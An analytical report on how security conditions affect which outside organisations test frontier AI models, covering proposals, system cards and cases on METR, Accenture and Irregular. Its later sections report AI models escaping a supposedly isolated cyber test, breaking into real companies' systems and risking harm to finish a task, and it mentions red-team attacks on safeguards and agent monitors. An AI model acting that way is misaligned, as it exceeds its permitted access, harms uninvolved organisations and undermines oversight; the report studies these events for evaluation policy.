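Even simple querying carries some risk. Someone with enough access can train a copy of a model on its answers, and a thief can use an evaluator's stolen password whatever kind of testing the evaluator does. Hurel and colleagues therefore want precautions at every level of access. Black-box testing is the cheapest way for newcomers to enter the field, but it would lose that advantage if black-box testers had to meet the same conditions as white-box testers. The taskforce also endorses proportionality, which should allow lighter conditions for lighter access, but it does not set a minimum for each level.

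The ratings are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents they cite did not involve evaluators. In one, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing trade secrets, and in another, hackers stole a customer-service chatbot's access tokens. The closest case is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is evidence of the risk when a lab hands over weights, but it is weak evidence about evaluators who work through an interface or on the lab's premises.

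The proposed controls include several that would affect who can become an evaluator:

- security screening of personnel;
- access that depends on the evaluator's clearance or on the scope of the evaluation;
- a mandatory assessment of the evaluator's security before it gets access;
- a security standard for outside access, with training for staff;
- policies for storing, moving and deleting transcripts.

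The taskforce makes the lab responsible for every technical control, including login security, accounts that expire automatically and protected hardware such as secure enclaves. The lab and the evaluator share responsibility for most procedural and contractual controls, and none belongs to the evaluator alone. Under this division, the lab would pay for the most expensive equipment, but an evaluator would still need staff to write policies, attend training and go through the security assessment. The cost of this work depends on whether the assessment is a two-hour questionnaire or an outside audit, and the taskforce does not specify which.

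"Clearance" is also ambiguous. It can mean a lab's own background checks, which the lab can use to sort evaluators into tiers, or a government security clearance. Neither the lab nor the evaluators control the government process, and it could be closed to many foreign researchers. The Frontier Model Forum sees particular value in outside assessors for highly specialised or classified subjects, where a government clearance might be unavoidable, but requiring one would be harder to justify for a test of whether a chatbot flatters its users.

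Hurel and colleagues warn that perceived security risks may be "stifling the third-party evaluation ecosystem", and they reject blanket restrictions on evaluators. They argue that labs refuse access because nobody has agreed what safe access looks like, so shared standards would make labs more willing to grant it. Leland similarly argues that a minimum standard can enlarge a market by giving buyers confidence. The taskforce's argument is plausible, but the taskforce gives no example of a lab that admitted a new evaluator because a standard existed.

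The report also doesn't estimate what any of the controls would cost or how many evaluators could meet them. The workshop participants were already involved in the field, so they were well placed to describe the risks of access but less likely to know who gave up before getting any. The report is good evidence of what experts consider sensible, but it cannot show whether the controls they list would shrink the pool of evaluators.

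### Proposals that start from access

Other documents focus more on what labs should give evaluators than on what evaluators should have. The September 2026 letter from the AI Evaluator Forum sets five minimum conditions, covering independence, diversity of views, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of a lab's highly privileged employees. It lists no security qualifications for evaluators, though it allows exceptions to protect customers' data and redactions for security.

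Two of the letter's conditions affect concentration. The first is that labs should embed several organisations with different expertise, which would prevent any one evaluator from getting all the work at a lab. The second would exclude organisations that have other significant commercial business with the lab. Large consultancies and technology firms are the most likely both to have a security department already and to have such business. A lab that applied strict rules on both security and independence could therefore rule out the small non-profits for weak security and the large firms for conflicts of interest. The letter has no legal force, but Transluce has said it will use the forum's related AEF-1 standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

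Under OpenAI's own principles of September 2026, several assessors would likewise each take the part that suits their expertise. As Constantin describes them, the first task is to check the company's safety cases, its structured arguments that it manages an activity's risks adequately. Assessors would also test safeguards with grey-box access and under realistic operating conditions. This division of labour leaves room for specialists, but anyone testing a live system's access controls sees how the lab defends itself, and labs have strong reasons to be careful about who learns that.

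Charnock and colleagues connect these demands with the European rules through three levels of access. They match black-box access to what the Code calls best practice, grey-box access to the state of the art, and white-box access to "more innovative" methods. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models much more capable than their predecessors. If security conditions get stricter with each level, the pool of eligible evaluators will be smallest for the models that most need testing.

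Charnock and colleagues suggest many safeguards that place little burden on evaluators, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, rooms at the lab for reading documents, escorts for visitors and non-disclosure agreements. They worry more about the burden on the lab, whose staff must set up these safeguards and may lack the time or experience. A shortage of security engineers at the lab could limit the number of evaluators even if every applicant were fully certified.

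*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits, rather than levels of access. They range from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. The higher levels need long and deep access to secret information, so they would probably bring stricter security conditions. Continuous verification also requires an organisation that can staff the work indefinitely, which would favour large evaluators even if meeting security requirements cost nothing.

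The British government's September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance reports that evaluators struggle to get the information they need. Hurel and colleagues summarise its reasons: companies worry about commercially sensitive information, access creates security and privacy risks, and labs have no established practice for sharing. All three concern labs' willingness to share, which suggests that security limits outside testing mostly because labs are reluctant, and that a certificate would help only where it reduced that reluctance.

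### Licences for evaluators

A licensing requirement would go further than anything in these documents, because a government could then bar unlicensed organisations from doing the work. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which leaked in October 2026, would not require evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The Next Web also reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

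Licensing would not necessarily reduce the number of evaluators. Like any shared standard, a licence that every lab accepted could save evaluators money and help newcomers prove themselves. But a lab that thought the licence too lenient could add its own conditions, which evaluators would also have to meet. A licence would bring in newcomers only if labs accepted it as sufficient or the law required them to.

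The table sorts the requirements by status. "In force" includes commitments that bind only the signatories of a voluntary code or the parties to a contract.

| Status | Requirement | Source | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Appropriate information security and protection of confidential information | *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Evaluators whose work a signatory counts towards its duty |
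| In force | Background checks for people who might reach unreleased weights | *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Employees and contractors of signatories, and probably evaluators with similar access |
| In force | Approval and screening of staff by the lab | Transluce | Transluce's team during its six-week pilot |
| Proposed | Assessment of the evaluator's security before access | Hurel and colleagues | All outside evaluators of closed frontier models |
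| Proposed | Access that depends on clearance or scope | Hurel and colleagues | Mainly evaluators who work with dangerous capabilities |
| Proposed | Accreditation | interface | Evaluators under the EU rules |
| Under review | Isolation, monitoring and incident notification | OpenAI | Outside testers who run high-risk evaluations |
| No public document found | SOC 2 or ISO 27001 as a general condition of access to a model | None | Unknown |
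| No public document found | Government security clearance for unclassified evaluations | None | Unknown |
| No public document found | A government licence in force for evaluators of frontier models | None | Unknown |

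## Published records: who tests frontier models

The written requirements leave most security decisions to the labs, so this section examines which evaluators they admit. Most of the public record is in system cards, which labs publish with new models to report on tests and safeguards. Labs write these cards and decide what to include.

### 519 evaluations in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the widest count. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card.

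Few outside evaluators test frontier models, and the same ones appear across labs. Some receive money from labs whose models they help evaluate. Most funding for evaluators comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. Researchers found that this funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if money reached evaluators at random.

Funding and evaluation can be concentrated to different degrees. If one foundation supported ten evaluators that each did a tenth of the work, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 10,000 for funders but 1,000 for evaluators. The figures would be reversed if ten donors equally funded a single evaluator. A dominant donor might enlarge the pool of evaluators by paying for several small groups' security, though all of them would suffer if it changed its priorities.

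The study also has no variable for security requirements. The outside share could be 32% whether labs had turned away dozens of groups without a SOC 2 report or no such group had applied. To connect the share to security costs, researchers would need to know which evaluators held certificates, when each lab began asking for them, and which groups applied unsuccessfully.

Undisclosed work is missing too, and labs have reasons to disclose selectively. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that alarming results can suit a lab, because evidence that a model is dangerous is also evidence that it is capable. Labs can promote such results by choosing whom to give access and what to feature in a card. An evaluator whose work a lab found dull or embarrassing may therefore not appear.

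### Two system cards from September 2026

Two system cards from September 2026 give an idea of who the outside evaluators are, but they cannot represent system cards in general or other labs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on September 3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes outside tests by the British AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports its own tests.

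| Outside evaluator | Lab | Work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assessed whether the model could automate AI research |
| Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | Spent about 74 hours trying to get past the safeguards against hacking |
| 10a Labs | Anthropic | Sent more than 6,700 prompts to the same safeguards |
| Gray Swan | Anthropic | Ran automated attacks on the model and its safeguards |
| Frontier Design Group | Anthropic | Ran an exercise that paired biologists with experts on language models |
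| AI Security Institute | OpenAI | Tested whether the model goes beyond the task it was given |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Tested, among other things, how often the model falsifies data |
| Irregular | OpenAI | Tested skill at attacking networks, exploiting software flaws and avoiding detection |

The two labs' evaluators overlap, although the table lists none under both. The British institute and Apollo had both tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR now works inside both companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* identifies Irregular as an evaluation partner of Anthropic as well. All three of OpenAI's evaluators in the table have therefore also worked with Anthropic, which fits the ICML study's finding about recurrence.

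The table also includes Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Frontier Design Group, which descriptions of the field seldom mention. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not include them in its examples of the small number of specialised private evaluators. It lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, alongside the British and American government bodies. Anthropic paid contractors to attack its safeguards, and a newcomer may find that kind of work easier to get than a broad assessment of risk.

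Other outsiders built tests that Anthropic ran itself. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop long virology tasks, and SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety produced the Virology Capabilities Test. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, worked with Anthropic on two tests of biological design. Including these organisations in a count of outside evaluators would change the result considerably. If the lab runs the test, the builder does not need access to an unreleased model, so the lab has little reason to inspect the builder's network. The builder's main security concern is that its questions might leak.

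An evaluator's name in a card is little indication of how much testing it did. METR had ten business days of API access to Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning, but ran only a few tests. Its assessment relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also used a source it could not disclose. In a simple count, this assessment and 10a Labs' 6,700 prompts would each be one outside evaluation.

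Anthropic's card contains one piece of direct evidence about security conditions. In discussing prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, Anthropic writes that it is "hardening the security requirements for external testing" as its models become more capable. Outside evaluators must now leave on the filters that block dangerous requests. When a filter stopped a request in Gray Swan's tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Opus 4.8 handled about half of the coding runs and 23% of all runs.

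This made little difference to Gray Swan's results, because attacks almost never succeeded against either model. But in a test of hacking skill, the older model's answers could hide what the new one can do. The condition requires no audit or new equipment, so it should exclude few evaluators, but it limits what they can learn. It apparently has exceptions, since participants in the biology exercises generally used a helpful-only version of the model.

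### Why other counts are much larger

The wider industry is much larger. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists. AI assurance covers any product or service that helps people check whether an AI system is trustworthy, so a firm that audits a bank's lending software for bias would count, even if it has never asked a frontier lab for access.

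The market for auditing companies' own systems differs from the market for testing unreleased frontier models mainly in who controls access. A bank can open its systems to any audit firm it likes, and there are thousands of potential customers. An evaluator of unreleased frontier models needs permission from one of a few labs. The American market also has evaluators who work outside frontier testing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) lists Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, as one of many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients.

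Third parties play a much larger role in public benchmarking, where evaluators need no permission. EvalEval, a research coalition that collects public benchmark scores, attributes 92% of its 134,652 entries to third parties and 8% to the models' developers. Internal work makes up 68% in the system cards, but the figures are not directly comparable because an EvalEval entry may be a single score that took an afternoon to produce. Still, many people test models once they are on sale, when anyone can pay for access.

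Much of this outside work concerns questions that rarely delay a launch. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) studied how developers and outsiders evaluate bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices, and described the coverage as uneven. An evaluator who can measure a chatbot's bias may not know how to test whether it could help someone make a virus.

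Many of the 524 firms in the larger count are probably consultancies and technology companies whose clients already expect security certificates such as ISO 27001. If certification were the only obstacle, more of them should be testing frontier models. Deloitte's part in Anthropic's virology tasks suggests that some can move into this work, at least by building tests. Most of the rest are more likely held back by a lack of expertise or interest, or by the labs' choices. This reasoning applies less to small specialist groups, which may have the expertise but lack the certificate.

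Small teams can evidently start doing evaluations, though it may take them much longer to get access to a model before release. In the talk *Third-Party Evals*, the co-founder of Harmony Intelligence described a one-year-old company with four research engineers that worked only on catastrophic risks and had already published two papers.

### Scarce expertise, expensive tests and few donors

Good evaluations of dangerous capabilities need specialists whom other employers also want. Dyno Therapeutics could compare Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology because it had been collecting their results since 2018. A new evaluator could not reproduce that record in a month, whatever its budget. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests that the market may pay expert evaluators less than their work is worth to society, and recommends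 public programmes to find and pay them. If so, some capable people take better-paid jobs instead, and lower security costs would not bring them in.

Tests have become expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

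Obtaining unrepaired software flaws for testing is a fixed cost, so it favours a few large evaluators, as an expensive security audit would. The cost also recurs, because a flaw loses its value for testing once the software's maker repairs it.

Computing power is a different kind of cost, because much of it comes from running tests and so rises with each evaluation. Testers told Axios that larger tests use so much computing power that building accurate security benchmarks is becoming unaffordable. In Salop's model, a per-evaluation cost raises the price of an evaluation but leaves the number of evaluators unchanged, because the customer pays. It does more harm to a non-profit that charges labs nothing and depends on a fixed grant. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for computing alone in its donor list, *Funders*.

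That grant came from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It gave Epoch AI at least $26 million in 2026. Few new groups can find another donor of that size, and many do not want to take a lab's money instead. METR, for example, takes no funding from frontier labs. The size of the pool therefore depends partly on which groups a handful of donors choose to support, and a group they turn down may have trouble paying for researchers, computing or security.

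Open Philanthropy says the British and American government institutes used benchmarks it had funded when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. It also expects rising security requirements to make it harder for outsiders to get access. It is well placed to judge because it funds many evaluators, but this is a forecast, and it names no group that the requirements have kept out.

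### Short windows and familiar partners

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. MindStudio, a software company, reports that Apollo Research had roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra. METR had longer with Mythos 5.1, but its ten business days were half of what the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

Short testing windows favour evaluators who have worked with the lab before. An established team can rerun its tests from the previous model on the first morning. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs tested Fable 5.1 on the same tasks that appear in Anthropic's cards for two earlier models. A newcomer would have to spend part of the window learning the lab's systems and adapting its own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* rates outside assessment as only a fraction as rigorous as the work of the best internal teams, and lack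 of time must be part of the reason.

When evaluators share a rate limit, each additional one leaves less for the others. According to Axios, researchers often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs together sent more than 13,000 requests and prompts. Under a hypothetical shared cap of 1,000 requests a day, that would take at least 13 days, counting each prompt as one request. Over three days, an equal split would give two evaluators 1,500 requests each, or six evaluators 500 each. A lab that admitted more evaluators under such a cap could end up with tests that are less useful, though it could also raise the cap.

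Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that labs give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He attributed the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that evaluators who depend on repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

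Labs may simply prefer people they know. The research community is small, and an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, while AI companies and safety officials reply that people from the labs are well suited to the work. Pressure for evaluators with weaker ties to the labs could bring in firms such as Booz Allen. A defence contractor probably already has secure offices and staff with security clearances, so a search for new evaluators might still favour organisations with extensive security.

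Demand for outside evaluators may also be limited. The Frontier Model Forum writes that labs bring in some outside assessors for extra capacity during periods of intensive testing, and that the right mix of assessments depends partly on a lab's in-house expertise. A lab that expands its own biology team may need fewer outside assessors, however secure they are.

Of these explanations, the labs' control over access has the best support. It accounts for the short windows and the rate limits, and testers describe it from direct experience. None of the testers Axios quotes mentions the price of a certificate or a clearance, which is evidence against security costs being the main complaint of people already in the field. However, groups that never got in would be the most likely to complain about those costs, and Axios did not interview any.

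Security may also underlie some of the other explanations. A lab might return to the same evaluator because it has already checked that evaluator's staff and systems, and checking a new one would take weeks. To outsiders, this would look like a preference for familiar partners. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends brokers to introduce evaluators to labs, which would be enough if newcomers lack only contacts, and accreditation, which would help if labs doubt newcomers' security or skill.

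### Records that could separate the explanations

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund and that an independent administrator choose the evaluators, an arrangement that would come close to testing experimentally what limits the pool. Bidders would have to meet requirements for technical quality, security, expertise and staffing. The administrator would then divide the work by rotation or open competition, without favouring incumbents, and part of the fund would support new entrants. Labs could object to an evaluator only over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications. If the pool grew under this system, the labs' choices had probably been the obstacle. If it stayed small, the administrator's records would show how many bidders had failed on security and how many on skill.

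*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines who was eligible for access in twelve African evaluation projects, how long access lasted, whether the team could renew it and whether the team depended on an intermediary. The same details about groups that had applied to frontier labs for access would be better evidence than a longer list of successful evaluators.

American states have begun to create official lists of AI evaluators. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn state designation as independent verification organisations by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. It does not require developers to hire them. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which should produce a public count, though it will mix frontier evaluators with firms that audit hiring software. Demand for auditors will rise at about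 the same time, because Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's pilot programme can select at most five organisations, so a small number there would reflect the legal limit, regardless of the cost of qualifying.

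## Case reports: METR, Accenture and Irregular

The histories of METR, Accenture and Irregular show some of what evaluators had to do about security before a lab gave them access, which a count of evaluators does not show. METR has published its SOC 2 report, Accenture became an evaluator through a deal with Anthropic, and Irregular built a test environment from which AI models attacked real organisations. All three got access, so their cases are weak evidence about evaluators that gave up seeking it.

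### What METR's SOC 2 report covers

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* is narrower than the phrase "SOC 2 certified" suggests. It covers only security, though a SOC 2 report can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Insight Assurance, a Florida audit firm, examined the design of METR's controls as of August 1, 2025, and signed its opinion on December 16.

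The audit covered only the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, including the component that passes requests to labs' models and the databases that hold results. It excluded developers' experimental environments and the Amazon data centres that host the platform, and the auditor assumed that Amazon's controls were sound. The auditor concluded that METR's controls would serve their purpose if they operated effectively, but a Type 1 audit does not test whether they do.

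METR had about 30 staff at the time. The report lists leadership, research, engineering, policy and operations teams but no separate security team, and the engineers monitored the platform. METR bought ready-made services for much of the rest: Vanta for compliance, Checkr for background checks, Kandji for managing laptops and Datadog for monitoring. Amazon guarded the servers, and the British AI Security Institute had developed the platform. An organisation this small could therefore get a Type 1 report without a security team, at least with this much help.

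There appears to be no public figure for what METR paid or how many staff hours it spent. Its posts on security describe the controls in detail but give no prices.

METR does not seem to have obtained a Type 2 report since then. In February, METR (2026) cited only the Type 1 certification when describing how it protects confidential information, and it did the same in a security update on August 31. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, includes no announcement of a Type 2 report up to November 5. METR could have one that it shows only to labs, but it published the weaker report, so it would have little reason not to announce the stronger one.

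Labs let METR test their models long before it had either. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations by date and notes whether a company took part. The list had ten entries for work done in partnership with a lab by the day the auditor signed. The first, in March 2023, covers GPT-4 and Claude. METR was then a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent only that December.

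For most of those years, then, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can have required METR to finish a SOC 2 report before getting access. This is good evidence against the idea that certification determines which evaluators get access. But METR started when the field was new and models were much weaker. A group that applies today without a track record may face a requirement that METR never faced.

Three other entries, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download, had no company involvement. A new evaluator can build a track record on such models without meeting any lab's security requirements.

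### METR's standing costs and two attacks

Much of METR's security spending is a fixed cost that continues whether or not it is testing anything. According to METR, staff can reach most services only from approved devices, its computers run only approved software, and a central system collects logs and raises alarms. METR has its security tested and audited at least once a year, and outside experts advise it year-round.

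Background checks and one-to-one confidentiality training require more resources as the number of staff grows. The training includes live mock questioning, in which new employees practise deflecting sensitive questions. Measures for a single evaluation require the fewest resources. METR gives the model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and makes a secret copy of its own code that only the people on that evaluation can open.

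These controls did not prevent two incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) considers near-misses. In March an attacker got into a server that a researcher had set up outside METR's infrastructure and stole a key to publicly available models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR runs so many large tests that the extra use did not stand out, and the key had no spending limit.

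In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were probing its systems, possibly to gain access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that should have held only results from non-sensitive models but also contained some sensitive data. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it or reached any non-public data.

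The researcher's server in the March incident was not part of the platform the auditor had examined, so even a Type 2 report on that platform might not have revealed the problem.

After the incidents, METR hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from its consultant, Calif. Two such hires would increase a staff of 30 by about 7%, but a staff of five by 40%. METR can afford them more easily than most non-profits because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

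METR attributes this spending to the attacks and does not mention any lab requiring it. Anyone who holds keys to unreleased models is a target, so an evaluator would have to pay some of these costs even if labs dropped every written condition.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 six METR employees began work at Anthropic. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace, and that the six can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports. But it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

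As in OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, part of the security cost moves to the lab. Anthropic already manages laptops and secures a network for its own staff, so six more users should add little to its costs. An evaluator that worked only this way would hold few secrets on its own machines and have much less need for a SOC 2 report.

METR still has to maintain its own systems for work with other labs. It also has to pay the six salaries from its own funds, since it accepts no compensation for risk assessments. Six people is a fifth of its 2025 staff, and few small evaluators could spare that many.

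Embedded work can be much smaller, though. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October, it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research group, had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A group of five could spare someone for three weeks if a lab invited it.

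The loss of independence is harder to measure. An evaluator that works on a lab's laptop has to assume that the lab's security staff can see which files it opens, and they may be able to guess what it suspects. It may also have to leave its notes behind when the project ends. But the clearest restriction on METR so far has come from its agreement with Anthropic, not the hardware.

METR published its first results on November 5. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence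 it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

METR disagreed with its host, Anthropic, despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

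Anthropic would presumably have wanted the same redactions if METR had read the documents on its own laptops, and could have obtained them through a non-disclosure agreement. The supplied equipment therefore seems to reduce METR's independence little beyond what METR gives up in return for access.

METR also depends on labs for what it calls "significant free tokens", the credits that pay for running models, although it refuses money from labs and donations from their employees. The theft in March gives an idea of the amounts. A lab could slow METR's work considerably by withdrawing these tokens, without breaking any promise about access.

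Gyges objected in September that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Applying those rules would make the evaluations more credible, but in such a small field it could exclude a larger number of qualified people than requiring a SOC 2 report would.

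### Accenture, SecureBio and Hugging Face

If labs chose evaluators mainly for their security, large consultancies should do well. Accenture has tens of thousands of developers and surely a large security department. On September 18, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test the lab's models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work.

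Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages $200 million a year each, nearly three times what METR raised in six months. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) linked the deal to growing pressure on AI developers from regulators, companies and researchers to prove that their models are safe.

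Anthropic says it chose Accenture for its expertise in how businesses use AI in practice. Few non-profits have seen AI used inside a bank or a government department. Accenture's size may also have mattered, since a project this large needs a partner that can hire and manage hundreds of people.

The two companies also had a commercial relationship. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quoted Amodei as calling it Anthropic's "largest ever deployment". They also planned joint products for regulated industries such as finance and health.

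An evaluator with such ties has a reason to be lenient, because a finding that Claude is unsafe would hurt its sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would exclude organisations that do other significant business with the lab, which appears to rule out Accenture. Aswad (2026) asks more broadly in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

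Anthropic's own conditions are looser. They rule out only equity and financial or operational dependence on Anthropic. Accenture could probably survive losing all of Anthropic's business, so it may not count as dependent, although it has a strong interest in Claude's reputation. A five-person firm with one lab as its main customer would count as dependent. A rule against dependence can therefore favour large firms for reasons unrelated to security.

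Accenture bought much of its expertise by acquiring Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported in January that Faculty had about 400 staff and had worked closely with the British government. The purchase was part of a wider effort to make Accenture a leader in AI, so evaluation was probably not the main motive, but it shows how a large firm can enter the field quickly. If consultancies bought existing evaluators, each purchase would shrink the pool of independent ones, even though no evaluator had failed a security check.

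Security does not explain Anthropic's other choices well. Within a month of the Accenture announcement, it gave employee-like access to METR, a non-profit of a few dozen people that had disclosed two security incidents in August. SecureBio, another of its evaluators, is also a non-profit. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose production systems OpenAI's models broke into in July. A lab that ranked partners mainly by their security record would have had a reason to wait, though the attack does not prove that Hugging Face had poor security.

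Anthropic already knew the organisations in these counterexamples. METR had tested Claude since 2023, and SecureBio had helped to build Anthropic's virology tests. SecureBio may also have much narrower access than METR, and Hugging Face may never get any. The cases show that small organisations can meet Anthropic's conditions once Anthropic knows them and wants their skills, but they are weaker evidence about small organisations it does not know.

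EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, described other obstacles at a conference on October 15. Reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess, and inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Testing a complete agent (a model plus the software that lets it act) is still expensive. These obstacles involve security only indirectly, because repeating a test may require a model's weights, which labs guard more closely than anything else.

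Expertise, scale and an existing business relationship each explain the Accenture deal at least as well as security does, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which of them led to it. The size of the planned investment suggests that money will matter a great deal in embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators, and plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support them.

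### How Irregular's test environment failed

Irregular supplied some of the environments in which Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gone beyond those environments and gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

The models had to find a hidden flag in a test environment that Anthropic's instructions described as a simulation without internet access. The environment was actually connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Some models could not reach the fictional target, and one settled on a real company with the same name. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

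The problem went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began to look for it only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its own models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic started its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Neither of the two victims it managed to contact had detected the intrusion.

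Anthropic's own search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had been asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

METR's investigation of an accident at another evaluator will run for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. METR also now tests Anthropic's models, reviews its risk reports and has a team in Anthropic's offices. This concentrates a lot of outside oversight in one organisation, and trust built through earlier work explains that at least as well as the cost of a certificate does.

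### Who was at fault

Accidents like these are a good reason for labs to impose security conditions. The victims had no part in the tests and could not guard against a risk they didn't know about. The models also ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products, so the test environment had to contain the models.

Conditions that applied only to the evaluator would have left much of the problem in place. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where the models could search, and neither company checked every path to the internet beforehand or monitored the runs in real time. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but the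 effort missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had misread or disregarded considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It still believes that properly isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents.

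A general security certificate would probably not have helped, because it does not cover whether a particular exercise can reach the internet. Irregular is a security company, so a lack of basic knowledge is an unlikely cause.

The British AI Security Institute's accident that summer involved Claude Mythos 5 as well as OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The internet connection was intentional, and the institute has security monitoring that a small evaluator could hardly afford.

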